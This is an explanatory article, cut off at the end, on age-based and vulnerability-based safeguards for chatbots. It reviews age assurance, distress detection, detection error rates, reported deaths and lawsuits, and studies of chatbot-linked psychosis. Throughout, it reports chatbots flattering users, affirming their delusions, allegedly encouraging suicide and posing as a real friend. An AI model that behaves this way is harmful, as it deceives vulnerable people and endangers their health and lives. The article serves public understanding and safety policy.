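# Age-based and vulnerability-based safeguards for conversational AI

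## What are age-based and vulnerability-based safeguards?

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI that answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework and paperwork, but also for company, advice and comfort, and some users have come to serious harm during long exchanges with them. Chatbot companies and the lawmakers who regulate them have two main ways to protect users from such harm. An age-based safeguard applies when a user is, or seems to be, under a set age, usually 18. A vulnerability-based safeguard applies when something in a user's conversation, behaviour or circumstances suggests danger, whatever the user's age. A universal safeguard, by contrast, applies to every user.

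OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes all three kinds of safeguard. OpenAI promised parental controls for teenagers' accounts, which are an age-based safeguard. It also planned a vulnerability-based safeguard that would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which is slower because it works through a problem before answering. Every user already received reminders to take a break during long sessions, a universal safeguard.

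A distress detector is a vulnerability-based safeguard because it acts only when it finds a sign of danger, though it can look like a universal one because it monitors every user. Its value depends on how accurately it identifies those signs, whereas a universal safeguard such as a break reminder only has to track time.

### One message, three ages

A user might write to a chatbot at 3 a.m. that the chatbot has chosen him for a mission. He could be 16, 36 or 76.

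If the service has his age right, age-based safeguards apply at 16 before he types a word. He may be in a teen mode, a version of the chatbot with stricter content rules and features for users treated as minors. Or he may have no open-ended chat at all, under the policy for under-18s that Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Neither safeguard depends on the mission. At 36 and at 76 he gets the ordinary adult product, as does a 16-year-old who typed in a false date of birth.

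Vulnerability-based safeguards respond to what a message says, whether it comes from a boy or a man of 76. The service might gently question a worrying belief, suggest sleep, offer a crisis line or alert someone the user trusts. But it first has to recognize the risk, and the user could be drafting a screenplay. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the remark as play, and could subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it. Age may still affect which response is appropriate once the service detects a risk. The boy has parents to call, while the man may be showing the first signs of dementia and need a doctor who knows him.

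Universal safeguards work without detecting which users are young or vulnerable. If the model's replies never confirm that it has chosen anybody, and regularly remind people that they are talking to software, all three users benefit. The screenwriter gets the same treatment and will probably find it a nuisance. Universal safeguards can't summon help for this particular man, because they involve no judgement that he needs it.

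Both adults have real counterparts. Jonathan Gavalas of Florida was 36 when he died by suicide in October 2025. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes his father's lawsuit, which alleges that Google's Gemini sent him on a mission near Miami's airport. Thongbue Wongbandue was 76 and cognitively impaired after a stroke. He died after setting off in March 2025 to meet a friend in New York who was in fact a Meta chatbot, according to The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot*.

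### Whom to protect, how to identify them, what to change

Arguments about these safeguards often conflate three decisions: whom to protect, how to identify those people, and what to change for them. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, made all three in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He chose to protect users under 18. To identify them, OpenAI would build a system that estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, treat users as under 18 when in doubt, and ask for an identity document in some cases or countries. For users under 18, ChatGPT would refuse flirtatious talk and any discussion of suicide, even in fiction, and OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a teenager with suicidal thoughts.

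People can accept one of these decisions and reject another without contradicting themselves. Someone may want strong protection for teenagers but object to showing a passport to a chatbot company. Someone else may accept the age check but think it absurd that a 17-year-old can't get help with a short story about suicide.

Different bodies can also make the decisions. Under ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), an international standard for age checks, a "policy maker" sets the age rule, including the age limit, a "provider" works out whether a person meets it, and a "relying party", such as a website, decides on access. In Altman's plan, OpenAI fills all three roles, though a legislature can take over as policy maker.

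Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and found that "age verification" could mean inspecting a document, estimating age by algorithm, accepting a self-reported age, or having an access rule. They propose recording four things for any system: the evidence it takes in, the component that evaluates the evidence, the resulting claim about age, and the decision based on that claim.

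The same separation helps with vulnerability-based safeguards. In response to the Gavalas suit, Google said Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. If that is right, the software detected at least some of the danger, and much of the dispute is about whether a referral was an adequate response. O'Brien reported that the family's lawyer said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers.

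Some protections depend on both the user's age and signs of vulnerability. For example, OpenAI's parental controls notify parents when the system detects that their teenager is in acute distress.

### Age assurance, risk signals and sycophancy

Age assurance is the term for any method of establishing a user's age. It need not reveal the user's name or exact age, since knowing that they are over 18 is often enough. Three forms matter for chatbots.

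Age verification relies on a document or record, such as an identity card. The checker confirms that the document is genuine, current and the user's own, then calculates the user's age from the date of birth. The user doesn't always have to reveal that date. In an example from ISO/IEC, a digital wallet on a phone sends a cryptographic proof that its owner is over 18.

Age estimation uses software to estimate a person's age from a physical trait, usually their face in a selfie. The software may also check that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera.

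Age prediction means judging a user's age from how they use an account, including the times of day they use it and the topics they discuss. The user doesn't have to do anything and may never know that it has happened. The term is common among chatbot companies but not universal. ISO/IEC class behavioural methods as a type of estimation, and reserve "inference" for deducing age from verified facts, such as holding a credit card. Ma and colleagues use "inference" for judging age from signals that a service already has, such as the age of an account.

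A service can also ask for a date of birth and accept the answer without checking it. This is called self-declaration, and a child can get around it by lying. Services can use several methods in turn, for instance by predicting every user's age and asking for a document only from adults who dispute the result.

Age-based safeguards use evidence of age, and vulnerability-based safeguards use risk signals, which are things in a conversation or pattern of use that suggest a person may be in danger. A statement of suicidal intent is the clearest example. The 3 a.m. message is harder to judge because each part of it is innocent on its own. Many people are awake at that hour, and many enjoy stories about secret missions. OpenAI has acknowledged that signals can be subtle and that some risks become clear only over time. This is a problem because the company had also found that its safeguards can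 become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

One possible danger behind the message is chatbot-associated psychosis, popularly called "AI psychosis", in which delusions or other psychotic symptoms begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term is a description, not a diagnosis, and does not specify how much the chatbot contributed to the illness.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, is one suspected contributor. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the psychologist Mitch Prinstein testified that chatbots "are designed to agree with users about almost everything". He was worried about teenagers, who need some friction with other people to learn empathy and compromise. The harm is more direct for someone with a delusion. ChatGPT's overly agreeable training led it to support some users' delusional thoughts,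 according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides*. A sycophantic model might ask the man at 3 a.m. what his mission is. Because sycophancy is a property of the model and not of the user, training it out creates a universal safeguard.

### How sorting goes wrong

Age-based and vulnerability-based safeguards both make mistakes, and the same four terms describe them. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 20 are in danger. A detector catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980.

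| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 49 people the detector wrongly flagged are false positives, and the 4 people in danger it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all users who have the condition being detected, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

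So this detector flags four-fifths of the people in danger and leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged, but about three-quarters of the people it flags are not in danger. This problem is not visible in the overall accuracy. The detector is right about 947 users in 1,000, while one that never flagged anyone would be right about 980.

The low base rate causes this problem, and real base rates can be far lower than 2%. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week send messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, Axios reported. With the same detector, a smaller share of flags will be correct when the condition is rarer.

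When an age-based safeguard is designed to detect minors, an adult placed in teen mode is a false positive and a 15-year-old given the adult version is a false negative. The labels are reversed if the system is designed to detect adults, like an ID check at a bar. The base rate is the share of users who are under 18, which is presumably much higher than 0.07%, so at the same accuracy a smaller share of the users flagged would be false positives. Altman's rule of treating doubtful cases as under 18 produces more false positives but fewer false negatives.

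### Why policy began with minors

The deaths of two boys first brought chatbots before American courts and Congress. Sewell Setzer III of Florida was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after sexualised exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, and Character.AI introduced new limits for minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Adam Raine of California was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam's suicidal thoughts long predated his use of ChatGPT and that the chatbot pointed him to help more than 100 times. No verdict has settled what part the chatbots played. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's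 suit and several others, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Families' cases against OpenAI were still before a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Raine's father and Garcia both testified on September 16, 2025, at what Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. All five witnesses' opening statements concerned children. Senator Richard Durbin compared the task to his campaign against tobacco sales to the young, and said that few other issues united the Senate Judiciary Committee. Prinstein gave a developmental reason for protecting adolescents: they are unusually sensitive to social feedback and worse at stopping themselves. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, asked Congress to require age assurance.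 The month before, the press had also reported cases involving adults, namely Wongbandue's death and a killing and suicide by a 56-year-old ChatGPT user with paranoid delusions. But the most visible changes followed the children's cases. Altman published his plan for teenagers on the day of the hearing. In late October two senators announced a bill to ban chatbots for young users, and Character.AI announced its own ban a day later. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about harms that an age limit might not address. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT's default model in October to recognise distress in users of any age (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). Older users received separate attention in July 2026, when the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published letters to chatbot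 companies about ageing, with the Reuters report on Wongbandue among the references.

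## Which groups of users are known to have suffered severe harm?

Most people known to have suffered severe harm are adults, although the first policies focused on minors. Adults are the majority in publicly reported deaths, in hospital records and among people who report harm to support groups. But minors make up about a quarter of the reported deaths, compared with roughly 3% of all suicides in the United States, so the risk to each young user may well be higher than the risk to each adult. Researchers would need to know how many people of each age use the main chatbots to confirm this, and companies have published little about how many of their users are minors.

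### Reported deaths by age

By November 2026, families, police or journalists had publicly linked the deaths of at least 21 people to their conversations with chatbots. Most of the 21 lived in the United States. The count includes deaths from accidents and illness as well as suicides. It leaves out people killed by users, and users who consulted a chatbot to plan an attack.

| Age at death | Deaths | Of which suicides |
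|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 to 24 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 to 39 | 7 | 5 |
| 40 to 64 | 3 | 3 |
| 65 and over | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 17 |

The five minors were 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 years old. The other 16 of the 21 people were adults, and a safeguard that ends at 18 would not have applied to them even if the service had known their exact ages. The one person over 65 was Thongbue Wongbandue.

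Deaths fall steadily with users' age once the different widths of the age bands are taken into account. The number of deaths averages one per year of age from 13 to 17, about one for every two years of age from 25 to 39, and about one for every eight from 40 to 64.

These are reports and allegations, and courts have tested almost none of them. The total is also very small next to the number of users who must have died by suicide for any reason. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026. At a worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to ChatGPT beforehand, as they might have talked to a friend or searched the web, so the existence of such cases can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. The count of 21 could also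 be a severe undercount, because a death enters the public record only if somebody reads the conversations and tells a reporter, a lawyer or the police.

### How news coverage changes the picture

The people affected are much younger in the most systematic study of press reports. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for articles in English or French that described a specific person's psychiatric crisis and linked it in time to chatbot use. Two coders read each article and recorded the person's age, the outcome, the evidence and how the article described the cause. The study covered 71 articles on 36 cases.

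Adults aged 18 to 64 appeared in 35 articles, minors in 21 and a person of 65 or over in one. The remaining 14 gave no usable age. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 articles about minors (90%) and in 17 of the 35 about adults (49%).

Those percentages are shares of articles, not death rates, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The abstract confusingly calls some of the totals "cases", giving outcomes for 61 of them when the study found only 36. Even a count of people would lack a denominator, as Chung and colleagues stress, because the sample could not include anyone who used a chatbot without a crisis.

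Minors account for 19 of the 37 articles that reported a death and gave an age (51%), but only 5 of the 21 people in the table above (24%). The two counts cover different periods, but that doesn't explain the gap, because four of the 17 people who died before the study's last article appeared in January 2026 were minors, which is also 24%. The most likely explanation is that a teenager's death gets about twice its share of coverage.

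Character.AI is an extreme example. All ten articles about it concerned minors, and eight reported a suicide. The public record links only two suicides to the service, those of Sewell Setzer and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, so the eight articles were probably about the same two deaths.

Only two of the 21 articles about minors described someone who was not reported dead, compared with 18 of the 35 about adults. Newspapers probably rarely write about minors who survive, since it seems unlikely that nearly all teenagers who get into trouble with chatbots die. Editors have good reasons not to identify a living child with a psychiatric illness, and the child's parents have even stronger ones, whereas adults can decide for themselves to tell their stories.

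Lawsuits also affect which cases appear in the sample. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded anything about legal action, 42 mentioned a suit. Chung and colleagues note that litigation gives journalists a ready narrative, named parties and documents such as chat transcripts. It also favours deaths, which make stronger legal claims than temporary distress. Lawsuits can draw attention to adults as well as children. In November 2025, two legal groups filed suits against OpenAI over the deaths of a 17-year-old, a 26-year-old and a 48-year-old.

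The timing of the articles probably matters as well. The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards, but the earliest one included dates from September 16, 2025, the day of the Senate hearing on chatbots. The coders screened only the first 100 results for each query, and recent stories probably displaced older ones. The study therefore covers four months in which children's deaths were at the centre of American debate.

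The articles also give little medical detail. Just over half had no usable information about the person's psychiatric history, four of the 71 mentioned an alternative explanation, and one relied mainly on police or medical documents. They show which harms the public heard about, but they are poor evidence of who was vulnerable beforehand.

### What hospital records show

Medical records avoid some of these problems because patients don't need a lawyer or a journalist to appear in them. The largest study so far, published by Bergson and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026, comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, the researchers judged that 28, or about one in 7,700, had psychosis linked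 to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

The researchers searched some 578,000 records for words connected with AI, kept the patients who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, and read what was left. That gave them 73 people in three groups:

- 28 whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use
- 17 who used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes
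- 28 whose delusions featured AI but whose records mentioned no chatbot use

Some patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and they were as numerous as the patients whose symptoms a chatbot seemed to worsen. People with psychosis have long built delusions from the technology around them, so a patient who talks about AI has not necessarily been harmed by it.

Лищук (2026) reported in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* that all 73 patients were between 17 and 81 years old, with a median age of 32. The 28 affected patients were significantly younger than the others. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean blog post and the weakest of these sources, gives their median age as 27.5. That figure is consistent with the other findings and would make the typical affected patient a young adult about ten years too old for a teen mode. Since no patient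 was younger than 17, the study provides almost no evidence about children.

The groups differed more sharply in the share of patients in their first episode of psychosis than in age. Seventeen of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users and eight of the 28 with AI-themed delusions. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts. Even if a service knew its users' diagnoses, protecting only those with a history of psychosis would have missed most of the affected patients.

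The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new ones in only three. A person in a first episode may already have had strange ideas for weeks before using a chatbot. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggested to Psychiatric News that people at this stage are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

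Another possible explanation is that doctors recorded chatbot use more often in first-episode patients because they interview them at greater length. The study also used data from one hospital and a classification that nobody has validated clinically. Lee argues that 0.013% could be too low because doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who is becoming psychotic may use chatbots more.

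John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories. He told Harvard University (2026) that it never came, and that what he saw in emergency departments and clinics seemed very different from the press reports. His experience can be reconciled with that of the Vanderbilt clinicians. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, which is about one a month at a very large hospital. A clinician looking for such patients could notice an increase that seemed negligible to someone expecting a wave.

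### The Danish records

A Danish study counted more kinds of harm. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University searched the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness (a total reported by Fortune). They looked for notes compatible with harm, a deliberately low standard. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, concerning 126 patients. The notes suggested possible harm to 38 of those patients, including worsened delusions in 11, according to PsyPost. Other notes described encouragement of self-harm or worsened eating disorders.

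Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07%, roughly five times the Vanderbilt share. Most of that difference disappears if only delusions are counted, since 11 in 54,000 is 0.02%, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. These two figures agree reasonably well, given the small numbers and the different rules for what counts. Both hospitals' records suggest that psychiatrists note a chatbot-related worsening of psychosis in one or two of every 10,000 patients.

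How many cases go unrecorded is unknown. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard believes the Danish cases are only a small part of the total, and that notes of possible harm became more frequent over time. That increase could reflect more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors who have heard of the problem. Østergaard was firmer in his view that chatbots are risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This warning is based on diagnosis, so it applies at any age.

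Both studies can only find people who reached psychiatric care, so they miss anyone who died first or never sought help. Because their denominators consist of patients, they are also poorly suited to detecting harm in people with no mental illness, and the Vanderbilt percentage can't be used to estimate the risk to an average ChatGPT user.

### People who report harm themselves

Some people report harm to a support group instead of a hospital or newspaper. The Human Line Project, a Canadian support group, collects accounts from people who believe a chatbot damaged their mental health or a relative's. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the group had almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026.

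*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the group's reports, submitted through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026. People wrote about themselves in 95 reports and about somebody else, usually a relative or partner, in the other 90. Pairs of clinicians coded each report and judged that delusions were present in 102.

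The median age was 35, and half of the people were between 27 and 45. Thirteen were under 18, or about 8% of those whose age was known. Twelve of these 13 reported for themselves, which is odd because the first question on the form for relatives is whether the affected person is a minor, and parents seem the obvious people to fill it in. Perhaps parents of a harmed teenager go to a doctor or a lawyer first, or many don't know about the harm. In either case, this low number is weak evidence that few minors are harmed.

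The harms look quite different from those in the news. Four of the 185 reports (about 2%) described a suicide, whereas two-thirds of the outcomes that Chung and colleagues coded were fatal. More than half of the reports described isolation, a third the breakdown of a relationship, a fifth a hospital admission and a sixth the loss of a job. Seventeen people lost their home and five lost custody of a child. Many of these are losses that only an adult can suffer, and few would be reported in the news. Measuring severe harm by deaths alone would count relatively more young people and leave out most of what the adults in this sample went through.

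Of the 95 people who wrote about themselves, 52 reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only eight reported a psychotic disorder. The form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians suspected a new mental illness in 83 of the 185 cases and a flare-up of an old one in 21. The pattern resembles Vanderbilt's, where most affected patients were also having their first episode. Here, however, nobody could verify a diagnosis, and the coders agreed only moderately on whether somebody was deluded.

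Everyone in this sample chose to report and already blamed a chatbot. The project's founder co-authored the study, and two other co-authors declared research funding from OpenAI for unrelated work. Morrin and colleagues describe the results as an early signal and make no claim about prevalence or cause.

Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents Setzer's mother, estimated that about 250 people had contacted it about chatbot harms since May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). They reported suicide, self-harm, dependency, lost sleep and delusions. Jain thinks children are particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing, but she has seen harm across age groups. One of her clients, Jacob Irwin, was a 31-year-old cybersecurity professional who came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he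 had discovered how to bend time. He survived after repeated involuntary hospital stays. Because the organisation sues chatbot companies, it hears from people who want to sue them, so its 250 contacts are better evidence of the range of people affected than of how common harm is.

### Men and boys

All of these collections contain more men than women. Men account for about 80% of the people who contacted Tech Justice Law, about 70% of the Human Line Project reports that gave a gender, and 68% of the 28 Vanderbilt patients. Of the 21 people in the table of deaths, 14 were men or boys.

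The Vanderbilt figures suggest that chatbots are not especially dangerous to men. Men were 66% of all 73 patients whose records the researchers read, including those whom no chatbot had harmed. Men also account for about four-fifths of suicides in the United States. These background patterns could explain most of the imbalance between men and women among those harmed, and differences in who uses chatbots heavily could explain the rest.

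### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The figures so far cover dozens or hundreds of people, but OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 run to the hundreds of thousands. Besides the 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the company estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional reliance on the chatbot.

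Morrin and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly users from February 2026. If the October percentages still held then, about 630,000 people a week showed signs of psychosis or mania, about 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning, and the same number showed signs of emotional reliance. Adding these groups together could count the same person more than once, and multiplying by 52 would overstate the yearly total because many of the same people return each week.

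These are signs of distress in a conversation, and most of them needn't involve any harm from the chatbot. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so a service that a tenth of humanity uses would have millions of users with the illness even if it had never made anyone worse. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide may have had that plan for months, and may be better off for telling a chatbot that suggests a crisis line.

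OpenAI's estimates are still the best indication of how many adults and teenagers a vulnerability-based safeguard might have to deal with. They can't be used to tell which age group is in more danger, because OpenAI didn't break them down by age. The 0.07% also isn't comparable with Vanderbilt's 0.013%. OpenAI's figure is a share of ChatGPT users in a week, based on their messages, while Vanderbilt's is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, based on researchers' judgement of their records.

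Stephan Taylor, chair of psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, welcomed OpenAI's efforts to reduce such conversations but worried that they would not be enough, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. He was particularly concerned about people whose age, mental health or social situation already made them prone to psychosis.

### From numbers of cases to risk per user

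A company that wants to know where most of its known casualties are can count cases. A parent who wants to know whether a 15-year-old is in more danger than a 35-year-old needs a rate, which means dividing the cases in each group by the number of users in it. In symbols, with D for deaths and U for users, the relative risk for minors is

(D_minors ÷ U_minors) ÷ (D_adults ÷ U_adults).

Five minors and 16 adults are reported to have died. Given those counts, whether the reported death rate per user is higher for minors or adults depends only on what share of users are minors.

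| Minors as a share of users | Risk per minor compared with risk per adult |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 times as high |
| 10% | 2.8 times as high |
| 20% | 1.3 times as high |
| 25% | 0.9 times as high |

These shares are assumptions chosen to show the range. The same 21 deaths imply that minors are in far greater danger than adults if one user in 20 is a minor, but in no extra danger if one in four is. If a minor's death is twice as likely as an adult's to become public, which the news coverage makes plausible, every figure in the right-hand column should be halved.

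Counting users is a crude measure because it gives someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same weight as someone who talks to a chatbot all night. Jain told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people at the peak of a delusion or obsession were spending 10, 12 or even 16 hours a day with a chatbot. Forty-two of the 185 Human Line Project reports described use through most of the waking day, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight. If the danger lies mainly in that kind of use, the right denominator is the number of heavy users of each age, which is even harder to find.

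There is some information on how many people of each age turn to chatbots for help with their mental health, though the surveys disagree:

- In a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21 that Mills Rodrigo describes, 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. The share was 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21, so it must have been well below 13% among the younger teenagers.
- A national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 found that 25% used chatbots for mental health support, according to Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*.
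- *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* gives a range of roughly 25% to 50% from surveys of the German and British public and of American chatbot users.

Asking about "advice" is different from asking about "support", and surveys of chatbot users always produce higher figures than surveys of the general public. But none of these results suggests that it is mainly teenagers who use chatbots this way. In the panel, people just over 18 did so far more than those just under 18.

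### Are minors at special risk?

The best evidence that minors are overrepresented among suicides linked to chatbots comes from comparing those cases with national suicide rates. In recent US death statistics, the suicide rate is roughly 2 per 100,000 a year at ages 10 to 14, about 14 at ages 15 to 24, and mostly between 15 and 20 in older groups. Minors account for about 3% of all US suicides, but five of the 17 linked to chatbots, or 29%. People aged 65 and over account for about a fifth of US suicides and none of the 17.

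If chatbots had no effect, and the reported cases were a random draw from all the people who died by suicide after using one, we would expect perhaps one minor among the 17, or two if teenagers use chatbots unusually heavily. The actual number, five, is much higher. This baseline also matters when reading the table of relative risks. Even an equal rate of reported deaths per user among minors and adults would be worrying, because a 15-year-old is normally much less likely than an adult to die by suicide.

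The five who died were aged 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17, which may also mean that younger teenagers are overrepresented. Suicide becomes much more common between 13 and 17, so a random sample of suicides in that age range would contain mostly 16- and 17-year-olds. With only five cases, though, one more death could change the pattern.

But the reported cases are not a random sample. Parents search a dead child's phone, often pay for the account and have reason to ask what the child was doing on it. The adult children of a 70-year-old may never think to check for chatbot use. Lawyers and journalists were also looking for children's cases from late 2024 onwards. These biases would produce some of the excess among minors even if chatbots were equally dangerous at every age, but the size of the effect is unknown. If coverage doubled a minor's chance of appearing in the record, the five deaths would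 be equivalent to two or three, which is still more than expected. A stronger bias could account for the whole excess.

Clinical evidence on minors is scarce. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents took her to hospital after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and strange behaviour. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, sent over three months. The chatbot had wrongly told her that a boy returned her feelings and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours a night talking to it. Her manic symptoms resolved over three weeks of intensive treatment at home, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

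Aquilina believes this is the first report of its kind. It shows that a young adolescent can develop psychosis alongside intensive chatbot use, and how hard it is to tell whether the chatbot is to blame. The girl had a family history of mood disorder, earlier depression and suicidal thoughts, and a probable viral infection. She regularly drank energy drinks, had been bullied and was lonely. The chatbot kept her awake and flattered her, which could have triggered psychosis in someone already at risk, but she could also have become ill that month anyway.

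The other argument for special risk is the developmental one that Mitch Prinstein made to the Senate about adolescents. Michelle West, a psychiatry professor quoted by CU Anschutz, also considers the risks of psychosis greater for younger users, but she uses a different age range, treating the years from 12 to 25 as one period vital to brain development.

For psychosis, the later boundary fits the data better. Solmi and colleagues (2022), in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, pooled 192 studies and found that about 12% of people with schizophrenia and related disorders had become ill before 18 and about 48% before 25, with onset peaking at about 20. So roughly three times as many people first become ill between 18 and 25 as before 18. The Vanderbilt patients' median age of 27.5 is close to what we would expect if chatbots mostly worsen illnesses that were starting anyway.

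In the Human Line Project's cases, three-quarters of the people whose age was known were at least 27, which is past the usual age for a first episode of psychosis. Yet clinicians suspected a new mental illness in almost half of all the reports. Chatbots might be drawing in people who are older than usual for a first episode, or cases among people in their thirties and forties might be more likely to be reported because they have a spouse who notices and a job to lose. The data on suicide give some support to an age limit of 18, because the excess of reported deaths is greatest among people younger than that. But the risk of a first psychotic episode peaks at about 20, two years after a safeguard with that limit would end.

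## How do chatbot companies judge a user's age, and what changes for teenagers?

An age limit only helps if the service can tell who is under 18. OpenAI asks ChatGPT users for their age, compares the answer with how they use the account, and moves those who seem to be minors into a teen mode. Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat, and Anthropic bars them from its chatbot Claude altogether. Identifying teenagers may be the weakest step. In a large independent test in September 2026, ChatGPT's age prediction never reacted to testers who posed as 13-year-olds on accounts registered to adults. The teen mode refused sexual roleplay, but it named no hotline, professional or medical service in about a quarter of the cases where a teenager needed crisis help.

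### From date of birth to appeal

A 16-year-old who gives her real age when she signs up for ChatGPT goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens, the mode OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's terms exclude younger children.

If she types in a date of birth that makes her 19, she gets the adult version, and OpenAI has to work out her age from her behaviour. It began rolling out software for this in January 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics she talks about, the times of day she is active, how she uses the account and how long she has had it. It also considers the age she typed in, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts. All of them are indirect, so a teacher who prepares eighth-grade lessons every evening could look a lot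 like an eighth-grader.

If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, it automatically moves their account into teen mode. The user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the account with the teen protections.

If OpenAI mistakenly applies ChatGPT's teen protections to an adult, the adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the protections and stops predicting that user's age. Some adults can also verify their age in advance to avoid the prediction entirely.

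For everyone else the prediction can change, so someone may use the adult version for months and then be moved to the teen mode. Users can see their age category in the settings, but they can't edit their date of birth there.

Predictions can also change in the other direction, and a 16-year-old may lose her protections because ChatGPT reclassifies her as an adult. To get them back, she has to verify her age herself. A parent can't do it for her, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. Few 16-year-olds are likely to hand over a selfie to get more restrictions. Appeals will therefore work far better for correcting the age of adults in the teen mode, who have a reason to complain, than of teenagers in the adult version, who mostly don't.

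### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

The teen mode is the ordinary ChatGPT with extra instructions, filters and interface features. It works on free and paid personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, and teenagers can't turn it off.

The filters reduce graphic violence, risky viral challenges and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's rules for the model also forbid first-person sexual or violent roleplay with minors, even when it isn't graphic. OpenAI has explained that its principles for under-18s call for extra care when a teenager asks ChatGPT to help keep unsafe behaviour secret.

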